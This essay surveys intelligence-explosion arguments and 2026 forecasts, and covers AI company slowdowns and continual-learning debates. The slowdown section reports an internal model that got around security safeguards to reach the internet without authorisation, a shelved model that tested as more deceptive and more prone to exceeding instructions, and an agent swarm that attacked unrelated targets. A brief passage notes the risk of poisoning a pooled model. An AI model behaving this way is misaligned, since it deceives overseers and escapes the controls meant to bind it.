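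Vinge expected that if superhuman minds never arrived, the result would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Computing would become cheap and abundant, but people would not be able to make full use of it. This describes the two decades after 2005 rather well, because computers improved enormously while American productivity growth stayed low.

He also described what would happen if his prediction failed. If brains were far more powerful than most experts believed, or if machine minds were impossible, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. Commercial signal processing might be "awesome", but no machine would ever "wake up". People would probably see this as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress.

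Part of this prediction came true, but for a different reason. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s because chips were getting too hot, and designers switched to running many calculations in parallel. Design work did not become the barrier that Vinge feared. Software handles much of the detail, and Google has used AI to lay out parts of several generations of its own AI chips, although human engineers still direct the process.

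### The critics of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson disputed that smarter minds would lead to faster progress, arguing that people normally make the easiest improvements first. Students learn the most valuable concepts early, and factory workers improve more slowly the longer they have done a job. An engineer who repeatedly gets 1% smarter could reach infinite intelligence in a finite time, like Solomonoff's ever-faster researchers, if each round stayed equally hard, but later rounds would normally be harder.

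Hanson's best example is intelligence amplification itself. Computers had made chip engineers much more productive for decades, yet Moore's law had not sped up, because "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder." Average IQ scores had also risen at a steady rate throughout the twentieth century. This is strong evidence that progress can stay steady for a long time while tools improve. It is weaker evidence about tools that can take over the whole job, since engineers remained the scarce resource. The Straits Times reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Progress may therefore no longer be steady, though one doubling of the pace could also be a one-off gain.

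Max More, a philosopher, accepted that superhuman intelligence might come but doubted that it would change everything at once. A very fast mind would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and get slower people and organisations to cooperate. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains became visible, because they first had to reorganise their work. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". His objection is convincing for factories and hospitals but weaker for an AI company, where experiments run on the company's own computers and its own staff would use a better research tool.

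Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studied future technologies, argued that people specialise as knowledge grows, so a project needs more and more experts from different fields. A small group would find it very hard to get far ahead of everyone else in all of them, and would have to hire outsiders or trade with them. Sandberg also pointed out that the United States failed to stop others from developing nuclear weapons, but that the nuclear powers later managed to discourage their spread, so some restraint was possible despite rivalry.

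### Slowing down in 2026

Vinge's claim that nobody can hold back was partly tested in 2026, when people at the leading AI companies publicly asked for a slower pace. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. In his September essay, Amodei cited the faster progress since the summer and an incident in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to its task. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, but noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

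Besides signing letters, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the model was more deceptive than earlier models and more inclined to exceed its instructions to complete a task.

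OpenAI had strong rivals and a new flagship model nearly ready to sell, and withheld it. On the simplest reading of Vinge, this should not have happened. But a model that deceives its users and oversteps its instructions is also a bad product, so caution was partly in OpenAI's commercial interest. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. That objection matters here because a company can reverse a voluntary decision whenever its position gets worse.

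OpenAI also stayed in the market and competed on price and capability as before. It released two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, between its flagship releases of September and November, as Keverenge notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, fifty days after the company shelved its predecessor and between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned October launch. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI charged 20% less for the new model than for GPT-6 Astra and advertised a score 5.5 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost.

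Anthropic announced its own delays on 30 November. It put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work, as Constantin reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). Amodei also proposed legislation that would make companies wait before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which The Straits Times attributes to the need to balance safety against pressure from investors. The company had gone public earlier that month, and its shares had since fallen below their $83 offering price.

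A fixed wait slows the software feedback loop more when each generation takes less time. If a new leading model takes about three months to train, a 14-day wait makes each generation roughly 15% longer, while a wait of 60 to 90 days makes it 67% to 100% longer. These percentages would grow as AI shortens the rest of the cycle. Still, Anthropic's older models can keep doing research during the 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Over six generations, 14-day waits would add up to only twelve weeks.

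Amodei's reasons for not stopping altogether are close to Vinge's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) agrees that the American lead over China is short, but argues that a safe slowdown would take many years, far longer than the lead. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international deal. If China refused, competition would lead Lifland to resume research too, though as slowly as possible without losing.

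Some observers doubt that the companies are sincere. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that a slowdown was "literally impossible" and that Elon Musk, for one, would never slow down. Musk did back Amodei's September call, according to Axios, but that did not commit him to slowing down. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, distrusts the motives behind the proposals. In August he accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers, and he called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Amodei had replied in August, according to Fortune (2026), that the rules Anthropic has favoured often exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, so they burden the leaders most.

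If Sacks is right, asking for regulation is one more way to compete, and Vinge's argument stands. But if Amodei is right, the argument has a gap, because competition can also reward restraint. Amodei tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take an interest in the same practices. He has a stake in this claim, but he describes a mechanism that Vinge left out by assuming that rivals compete only on capability.

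The high cost of training also makes restraint easier than Vinge supposed, because only a few companies can build a leading model and they can watch one another. But their delays have lasted weeks so far, and Congress has passed no law to lengthen them. No leading company has yet held back while a rival overtook it for good, which would be the hardest test of Vinge's prediction.

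## The view that wide deployment drives the explosion

In Kurzweil's and Vinge's arguments, customers mostly supply money and a reason for companies to compete. Some more recent writers think customers matter much more, because they expect an explosion to come from the work AI does across the economy and doubt that a laboratory could produce one by itself. Some of them think AI systems will learn from the jobs they do and pool the results. Others think AI doesn't have to learn from its customers, because an economy that can automate ordinary work can use the proceeds to build more AI workers.

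### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* that he had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models, for jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips to post online. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human mental work.) He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, and they did not improve. A human editor notices what the audience likes, thinks about mistakes and is much better six months later, so Patel kept hiring human editors.

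The models lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from work after release through lasting changes to the model itself. A model normally doesn't change after release, so it can pick up a user's preferences during a session but loses them when the session ends, unless somebody writes them down for next time. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a line of beginners who get one attempt each. The teacher sends each student away after the first mistake and writes instructions for the next, but no student will learn to play this way, however good the instructions become.

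Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. An accountant can't transfer ten years of experience to a colleague, but whatever a copy of a model learns is a change to a set of numbers, and the developer could combine the changes from every copy. One model would in effect be "learning how to do every single job in the world". Patel thinks it might quickly become a superintelligence in practice, even if nobody improved its algorithms, and calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

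Six months later, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, added a more specific mechanism from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised agents would do paid work, then bring what they learned back to a central "hive mind" model, which would absorb it in batches.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) had already described most of this, using self-driving cars as the example. A car that learned only from its own driving couldn't compete with a fleet whose cars all sent their experience to one development centre. A fleet of N cars gathers a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would need, and the training cost per car also falls to 1/N. Tesla was then building about 100,000 cars a year with the necessary hardware. Drexler expected centralised learning to have the same advantages wherever many AI agents do similar work.

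### The next thousand agents

Pooled learning leads to an intelligence explosion only if a better model attracts more work, and that work teaches it enough to make the next round of improvement larger or quicker. Patel gives a reason to doubt that this will happen in the December essay. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot on the job, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might never see anything important that all the others had missed. He suspects that the benefits will follow a power law in the number of copies at work.

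Under a power law, multiplying the number of copies by a given factor always cuts errors by the same proportion. Suppose that errors fall as n^(−0.3), where n is the number of copies, and that a single copy makes 100 errors in every 1,000 steps. Both numbers are invented. The last column also assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins a job.

| Copies at work | Errors per 1,000 steps | Chance of finishing a 100-step job |
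|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | almost none |
| 1,000 | 12.6 | 28% |
| 2,000 | 10.2 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 6.3 | 53% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.6 | 85% |

Halving the error rate takes ten times as many copies each time, so going from 1,000 copies to 1,000,000 cuts errors about eightfold (1,000^0.3 is 7.9). The first thousand copies remove 87 errors per 1,000 steps, and the other 999,000 remove 11.

But an eightfold cut in errors is worth a lot to a customer. In the table, it triples the success rate on a long job, which may mean the tool no longer needs supervision. Sales could therefore surge even with weak returns in errors. By Cunningham and colleagues' rule for feedback loops, though, the loop would sustain itself only if customers wanted more than a thousand times as many copies each time errors fell eightfold. That could happen for a while, around the point where models first become reliable enough to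 do whole jobs, but it couldn't last, because the economy has a limited number of jobs to hand over.

Drexler's estimate was more favourable. With N copies deployed, if developers promptly fix the cause of each new error in every copy at once, the chance that any one copy runs into a particular error is at most about 1/N. But this limit applies to each error separately, and Patel's doubt is about how many different rare problems a job contains.

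### Early releases and moving targets

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Patel predicts how continual learning would change the AI industry. At present, a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's coding agent and finish it with Anthropic's. Once a model has spent months learning how a company works, changing supplier would be like firing an experienced employee and training a new one, so the supplier could charge much more. The company with the best model would also get more of the difficult work, which provides the most useful experience, so its lead would grow. Patel expects AI companies to offer subsidised prices in exchange for that experience, or to withhold their best models from any business that refuses to share its sessions.

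If models learned mainly from deployment, a company that kept its best model to itself would lose ground, whereas in the usual picture of a secret project, secrecy protects the leader. Anthropic, for example, used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. Under this assumption, it would have given up four months of learning, and a rival with a slightly worse model could have overtaken it by releasing sooner.

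In December, Patel had been less worried about a runaway leader. He expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years and to arrive in stages that rivals would soon copy. Earlier advantages that people had expected to snowball, such as data from chatbot users, had done very little to reduce competition. The August argument can still hold, because a rival can copy a method of learning more easily than it can copy the experience that customers have already supplied. But that experience has diminishing returns. With the exponent used above, a company with ten times as many copies at work as its rival makes half as many errors, which would win it a lot of customers but falls far short of a runaway lead.

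The August essay also objects to a common approach to regulation. Many proposals assume that a developer finishes a model, tests it for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, and then releases it. If the model changes every day in response to millions of sessions, regulators can learn little from a pre-release test about the version customers are using a month later. It would also be unclear when to start the wait that Amodei proposes before a new model may improve its successors. Pooling adds another risk, because a malicious user might plant something in the shared model that then reaches everybody. Patel concludes that governments shouldn't fix a safety regime in law now, and that if they want evaluations, monthly or quarterly inspections would make more sense.

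This problem comes from continuous updating, not from pooling itself. Drexler counted testing before release as an advantage of centralised learning, because engineers can collect experience from a whole fleet, train an upgrade and check it before any car receives it. A regulator could require the same testing for a model that learns in batches. But competition would push companies towards shorter batches, and a two-week test is no use for a model that changes every night.

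### Practice outside the data centre

In 2025, Patel saw deployment as a likely route to superintelligence. Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that it is a necessary route and will be slow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects that an AI improving itself in an isolated data centre would keep getting better at its tests without becoming much more capable in the outside world.

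Reed starts by observing that models become good at what they practise. Much recent progress has come from special training exercises, and at Mechanize, a company that builds them, one engineer may spend a week on an exercise that corrects a single weakness. For most kinds of work, the material for such practice doesn't exist. The internet is full of advice about negotiating or running a company, but it has few step-by-step records of people doing these things and the results. Programming is the main exception, because the code that programmers post online is the work itself. A model that learned more efficiently from its data would do better at programming, but not at work for which there is no data.

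AI researchers could try to simulate the missing practice, but Reed doubts that they could tell whether the simulation was any good. Even in programming, where work is relatively easy to check, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a well-known test. Reed also argues, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, that some information doesn't exist until a market creates it. For example, nobody knows how buyers will respond to a new kind of product before somebody offers it to them.

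If Reed is right, pooling speeds up learning less than it first appears to. A thousand copies can launch a thousand products at once, but if it takes a year to find out whether a product has succeeded, they all have to wait that long. In Ord's terms, more copies can make each generation of learning richer, but a generation can't be shorter than the time it takes to get results from the outside world.

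The argument is convincing for managing a company or designing a military drone, where success depends on how other people react. It is weaker for AI research, which companies do on their own computers and can partly check there. Reed accepts coding as an exception, because Anthropic is its own customer. The skills that produce the next model could therefore still improve rapidly, with other abilities following later. It's also unclear how much contact with the world an AI needs. A capable person who joins an unfamiliar firm is often useful within weeks, and an AI that learned as fast might need only weeks too. Reed answers that researchers couldn't develop such a fast learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But AI companies already have customers with many kinds of problems, so they wouldn't be starting from an isolated data centre.

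Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, doesn't think an AI's lack of worldly experience would keep people safe. An AI might manage a restaurant badly and still be a very dangerous hacker. In a November interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argued that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that left humans very little chance of competing with or controlling it.

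If Reed is right, policy that concentrates on what AI companies do internally would be misdirected, and businesses with detailed records of real work would have more bargaining power than they realise. AI companies might respond by entering industries one at a time and running the whole operation themselves, which would get them the data but take a lot of time and money.

### Notes instead of learning

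In a reply to Patel's June essay, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that progress doesn't depend on this kind of learning. He compares AI developers to aircraft engineers who have stopped trying to build a bird and want to get from the Wright brothers' aeroplane to the Boeing 737 as fast as possible. He thinks a model can adapt to someone's work without itself changing, if it can read enough about that work.

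Leading models in 2025 could take in a million tokens (fragments of words) at once. By one estimate, everything Lambert had published in the newsletter came to half a million tokens. He knew of nobody who had given a model the full record of their job in a readable form, so people were judging the models without the information a human colleague would have. Lambert expected products to manage this information better in 2026 and adaptation to feel rapid in 2027. He thought the result would be indistinguishable from continual learning.

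Patel's saxophone example is meant to show that notes can't do this. He also gave an example from programming, where notes should work best. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, summarises long sessions to save space, and it would sometimes undo an improvement that had taken a lot of effort because the summary had left out the reason for it. In November 2026, Patel still held that missing learning abilities make models less productive (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026), but by then he expected superintelligence by 2030 through the automation of AI research (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026).

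If Lambert is right, businesses will get useful AI workers sooner, but Patel's explosion becomes less likely. A long record of one company's work helps a model serve that company but not others. Most companies would also object to a competitor's model reading their records. The pooling that Patel describes requires lasting changes to a shared model, and only experiments can show how much customers' use contributes to those changes.

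### The case for automating ordinary work

AI could also make the economy grow explosively without learning from its customers, if it could do most of the work people now do. Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018) gave an early argument for expecting a gradual, visible build-up. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it doubled in any single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year. At a more ordinary 3%, doubling takes about 23 years, so Christiano's "slow takeoff" would be by far the fastest growth in history.

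Christiano reasoned that a worse version of a technology usually comes first because it is easier to build. A somewhat worse general AI would still be extremely useful, and would have transformed the economy by the time anyone built a better one. Nuclear weapons are the biggest exception. Critics pointed to chimpanzees, which have brains fairly similar to ours but almost no technology, as evidence that a small improvement can make an enormous difference. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers will try to make AI useful at every stage. Commercial deployment supports this reply, since companies sell weak models as soon as anyone will pay for them.

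Even so, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In the November interview he gave the same odds that a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year if nothing slows the companies down. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, so if that superintelligence arrived within the year and the economy then took off, the takeoff would be fast by his own measure.

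Drexler contributed the idea that an intelligence explosion could happen across a whole industry, without any single machine rewriting its own code. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), he argues that AI automates tasks, so it will also automate the research and development tasks that produce AI, and the technology will improve itself recursively. Some systems would design algorithms, others would test them, and others would translate documents or plan factories. General intelligence would be the industry's ability to produce new services on demand.

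This looks much more like the software business than like Good's ultraintelligent machine. But Drexler placed the products sold to customers outside the "inner loop" of basic research, which he thought could be fast and recursive without them. He anticipated today's wide variety of AI products, but not the claim that their ordinary work would drive the growth.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made that claim in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They noted that American labour productivity rose by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. About half of that growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and only a fifth, or 0.4 percentage points, came from research and development. About $5 trillion a year goes into capital and $1 trillion into private research. The gap in spending is wider for labour, with about twenty times as much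 going to labour in general as to research labour. Adding 1% more labour raises output by around 0.6%, probably about five times the effect of 1% more research.

The figure of one fifth probably understates the contribution of research. Without new technology, companies would soon run out of profitable ways to equip their workers, so part of the growth that economists credit to capital depends on invention. Research accounts for half of the productivity growth that remains after subtracting the effect of extra capital. If that remainder drives investment in the long run, research is responsible for about half of all productivity growth. Erdil and Barnett consider a different correction, which attributes all of the remainder to research, and find that research would then matter about as much as capital and half as much as labour. Under either correction, automating ordinary work would still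 be very valuable.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that automating AI research could cause an intelligence explosion on its own. Researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need compute. In American manufacturing, labour and capital are imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7. (At 1 or above, more of one input could make up for any shortage of the other.) If ideas and experiments started out equally important in AI research and had the same elasticity, an unlimited supply of AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would speed up progress only about fivefold. Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research.

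Their prediction that AI would automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could take over research has held up less well. They argued that research needs many practical skills, and judged that pure reasoning was enough for only six of a medical scientist's fourteen tasks. But AI researchers do most of their work on a computer and don't handle toxic materials or prepare tissue samples. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, while shop assistants and estate agents have seen no comparable change. No company has fully automated research, so the prediction could still come true, but AI developers are clearly among the first to feel the effects of AI on their work.

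Erdil and Barnett call their alternative a "general automation explosion". In this scenario, AI takes over more and more tasks across the economy, mainly because companies build more compute, and economic growth eventually becomes several times faster than today. This would surprise nobody, since waves of automation would have displaced many workers and changed public opinion about AI long before then.

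### Labour that can be built

A standard formula shows why automating labour could matter so much:

g = sA − δ

Here g is the growth rate of the capital stock, s is the share of output that people save and invest, A is the yearly output per unit of capital, and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Each year, an economy with capital K produces AK, invests sAK and loses δK, so its capital grows by (sA − δ)K. If A stays constant, output grows at the same rate as capital.

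Normally A doesn't stay constant. A second laptop does little for a worker who already has one, so output per unit of capital falls when capital grows faster than the workforce. If labour has the 0.6 share that Erdil and Barnett use, doubling the capital per worker cuts A by about a third. The numbers in this table are illustrative:

| | s | A | δ | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's economy | 20% | 0.33 | 5% | 1.7% |
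| Saving doubles | 40% | 0.33 | 5% | 8.3% |
| The same, once capital per worker has doubled | 40% | 0.22 | 5% | 3.8% |
| Labour can be built | 40% | 1 | 20% | 20% |

Doubling the saving rate gives today's economy a burst of growth that soon fades, because there aren't enough people to use the new equipment. In the last row, part of the investment goes into chips and robots that do the work themselves, so the workforce grows along with everything else and A no longer has to fall. The row assumes that $100,000 of such capital produces $100,000 of output a year and becomes obsolete much faster than buildings do. The resulting growth of 20% a year is in line with the models surveyed in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon*, many of which give that rate or higher once machines can do every task.

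The price of the machines matters as much as their abilities. If that $100,000 of capital produced less than $50,000 a year, it would become obsolete faster than the economy could replace it. In a 2025 interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu said they expected the economy eventually to double every year or two. With the same saving and depreciation, each $100,000 of capital would have to produce about $140,000 to $220,000 a year. The formula also holds only if AI and robots can do all the necessary work. If some essential tasks still need people, those people become the scarce resource and A starts to fall again.

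If A is constant, even 20% growth is only exponential. Growth accelerates only if A rises as the economy gets bigger. Erdil and Barnett expect it to, partly through formal research but mostly because people and firms get better at things by doing them on a larger scale. If each doubling of the economy raised A by 10%, growth in the last row would go from 20% to 24% and then 28%, and the doubling time would shrink from about three and a half years to less than two and a half. Ordinary automation would then make growth accelerate in a self-sustaining way, at a pace people could follow for the first decade or so.

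### Erdil against Kokotajlo

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, defended a version of this view on 27 November 2026 in a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the scenario "AI 2027". They debated whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Patel reports that Erdil put the probability at around 20%, and Erdil himself said 10–20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

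Erdil's main reason is that he doubts the software feedback loop. For an explosion that soon, AI would have to keep improving AI through many orders of magnitude, with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. He doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in that. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate so much after that that current weaknesses, including models' need for large amounts of training data, will soon disappear. That would remove most of the reason for deploying AI across the economy so that it can learn.

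Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040, about fifteen years earlier than he used to expect. In a 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Podcast, he put the full automation of remote work about thirty years away, and according to the description of *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Besiroglu considered an intelligence explosion implausible. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his reasons from an earlier discussion with Barnett. He thought AI was making slow progress in acting independently, in common sense and in routine physical work, which he considered harder than mathematics or coding. He now thinks such an explosion has a real chance of happening.

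The two also made predictions for 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, and control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. They agreed that even the lower of their two probabilities is high enough that the world needs a serious plan.

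## The view that the explosion happens inside AI companies

Kokotajlo's forecast reflects a view in which customers matter much less. Products bring in money and also serve as research tools, but the important feedback loop is inside a few companies, which use their own AI to build better AI. Before these companies existed, Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument against Robin Hanson, the economist who had disputed Vinge's Singularity in 1998.

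### Why a local loop could outrun the economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind, first in blog posts in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. As Yudkowsky describes Hanson's view, no single AI would contribute more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science. AI would take over the world's mental work bit by bit, and growth would speed up just as gradually.

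Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that the answer depends on how much extra intelligence an AI gets back when it invests its intelligence in improving AI, and how soon. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The key number is k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. Below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 and its output doubled every two minutes, which was slow enough to control. It was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, and without them k would have been just below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. (Unlike the loop strengths in Cunningham and colleagues' model, a constant k above 1 gives exponential growth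 and no more.)

Some improvements to AI take effect only after somebody builds a chip factory or a customer reorganises an office. An AI that rewrites its own software or rents more servers benefits almost at once. A feedback loop inside one company could therefore grow faster than one that runs through the wider economy, even if the gain from each cycle were no larger.

Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that the gains would be large. Natural selection didn't need more and more time for each step from early hominids to modern humans. An AI could also use its discoveries to redesign itself, which people have never been able to do with their own brains. This is suggestive, but Yudkowsky accepts that the problems that are hard for evolution may not be the ones that are hard for engineers.

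Even a fast loop would stay local only if others couldn't copy the results. Yudkowsky points out that China was growing by about 8% a year and Australia by 3%, because China could easily import knowledge that others had produced. But chimpanzees never caught up with our ancestors, because no genes crossed between them. He leaned towards a local explosion, mostly because he expected very high returns. In his extreme case, a company finds a trick that produces superintelligence in five seconds. It has no reason to sell the trick, even for a billion dollars, because using it for those five seconds is worth far more.

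Today's industry falls between Yudkowsky's scenario and Hanson's. Only a few companies lead, and they keep many of their methods secret, as Yudkowsky's local scenario requires. But he also expected AI systems to be so different that developers couldn't easily share improvements, and Hanson, who disagreed, has turned out to be largely right. The leading models have similar designs, and rivals usually catch up within months. Yudkowsky conceded in 2013 that the progress of open-source chess programs made Hanson's picture more plausible.

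### "AI 2027" and the forecasts of November 2026

Yudkowsky also thought Good's requirement was too strict, because a machine that was very good at computer science could start an explosion even if it was bad at, say, winning people over. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a month-by-month scenario. A fictional company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, and releases cheaper, weaker versions to the public. By March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a model that codes better than any human. Coding alone only quadruples the pace of its algorithmic progress, but within months it has a model that also surpasses people at research, and by the end of the year it has superintelligence.

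The scenario is set in 2027 because its team thought that was the most likely single year, though it was not their median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026.

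In November, the forecasters sharply shortened their timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the forecasters now think this will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The second milestone is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which they give a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

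Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. (The figure fits treating 80% as a share of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.) In August, their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive:

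| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste, meaning its judgement about what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising speed-up from each extra point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
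| Use Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming the software loop accelerates by itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Use their full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80% of that, its contribution could be from about 1.2 to 2.4. Lifland and colleagues use 1.2 as an estimate for May in one version of their model, so at the low end there would have been no rise since May to extrapolate. The model that produced the February date had also just given the present a very low probability.

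It was still right to move the forecasts a long way. When something you gave a 4% chance happens, your model is probably wrong, and here it predicted slower progress than occurred. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. I find that estimate more reasonable than the confidence suggested by six similar answers, because small differences in how quickly progress accelerates lead to very different dates.

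### A new method only has to work

Patel's essay of 13 November reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Progress in mathematics changed his mind most. He writes that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Patel (2026) says in *Noam Brown* that 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and used 130 billion tokens. He estimates that one person thinking full time would need about 4,000 years to think that much.

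Toby Ord objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel agrees, but notes that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability. Mathematicians mostly want to understand things, so working through conjectures is only part of their job, whereas AI companies mostly want a training method that gives better results and will use one that nobody understands. The work AI does best is therefore worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

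His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Its central idea is attention, which lets a model use information from distant parts of a text. Many researchers had already recognised the value of attention, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. AI agents that know the whole literature and try combinations of ideas without tiring might have found it sooner.

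The comparison with mathematics is good but imperfect, because training methods are harder to check than proofs. A computer can check a finished proof with certainty and little compute. Testing a new training method takes more compute, gives noisy results and may mislead, because a method that helps a small model can fail in a large one. OpenAI could solve Navier–Stokes mainly by having AI do more thinking, but a company whose AI did 4,000 years of thinking about training methods would still have to find the compute to test the ideas.

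### The objections Patel answers

In his follow-up of 24 November, Patel responds to a reader called Jim, who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what the essay describes. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and notes that a model that solves Millennium problems can't be his video editor. But he expects AI research to be one of the exceptions. If AI can do that research, it could make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the resulting models would be better at Jim's job too.

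This answers Jim, because weak performance in most offices doesn't tell us much about performance at an AI company, just as a brilliant chip designer may be no use in a restaurant. But it doesn't establish that AI research is an exception, which the next objection addresses.

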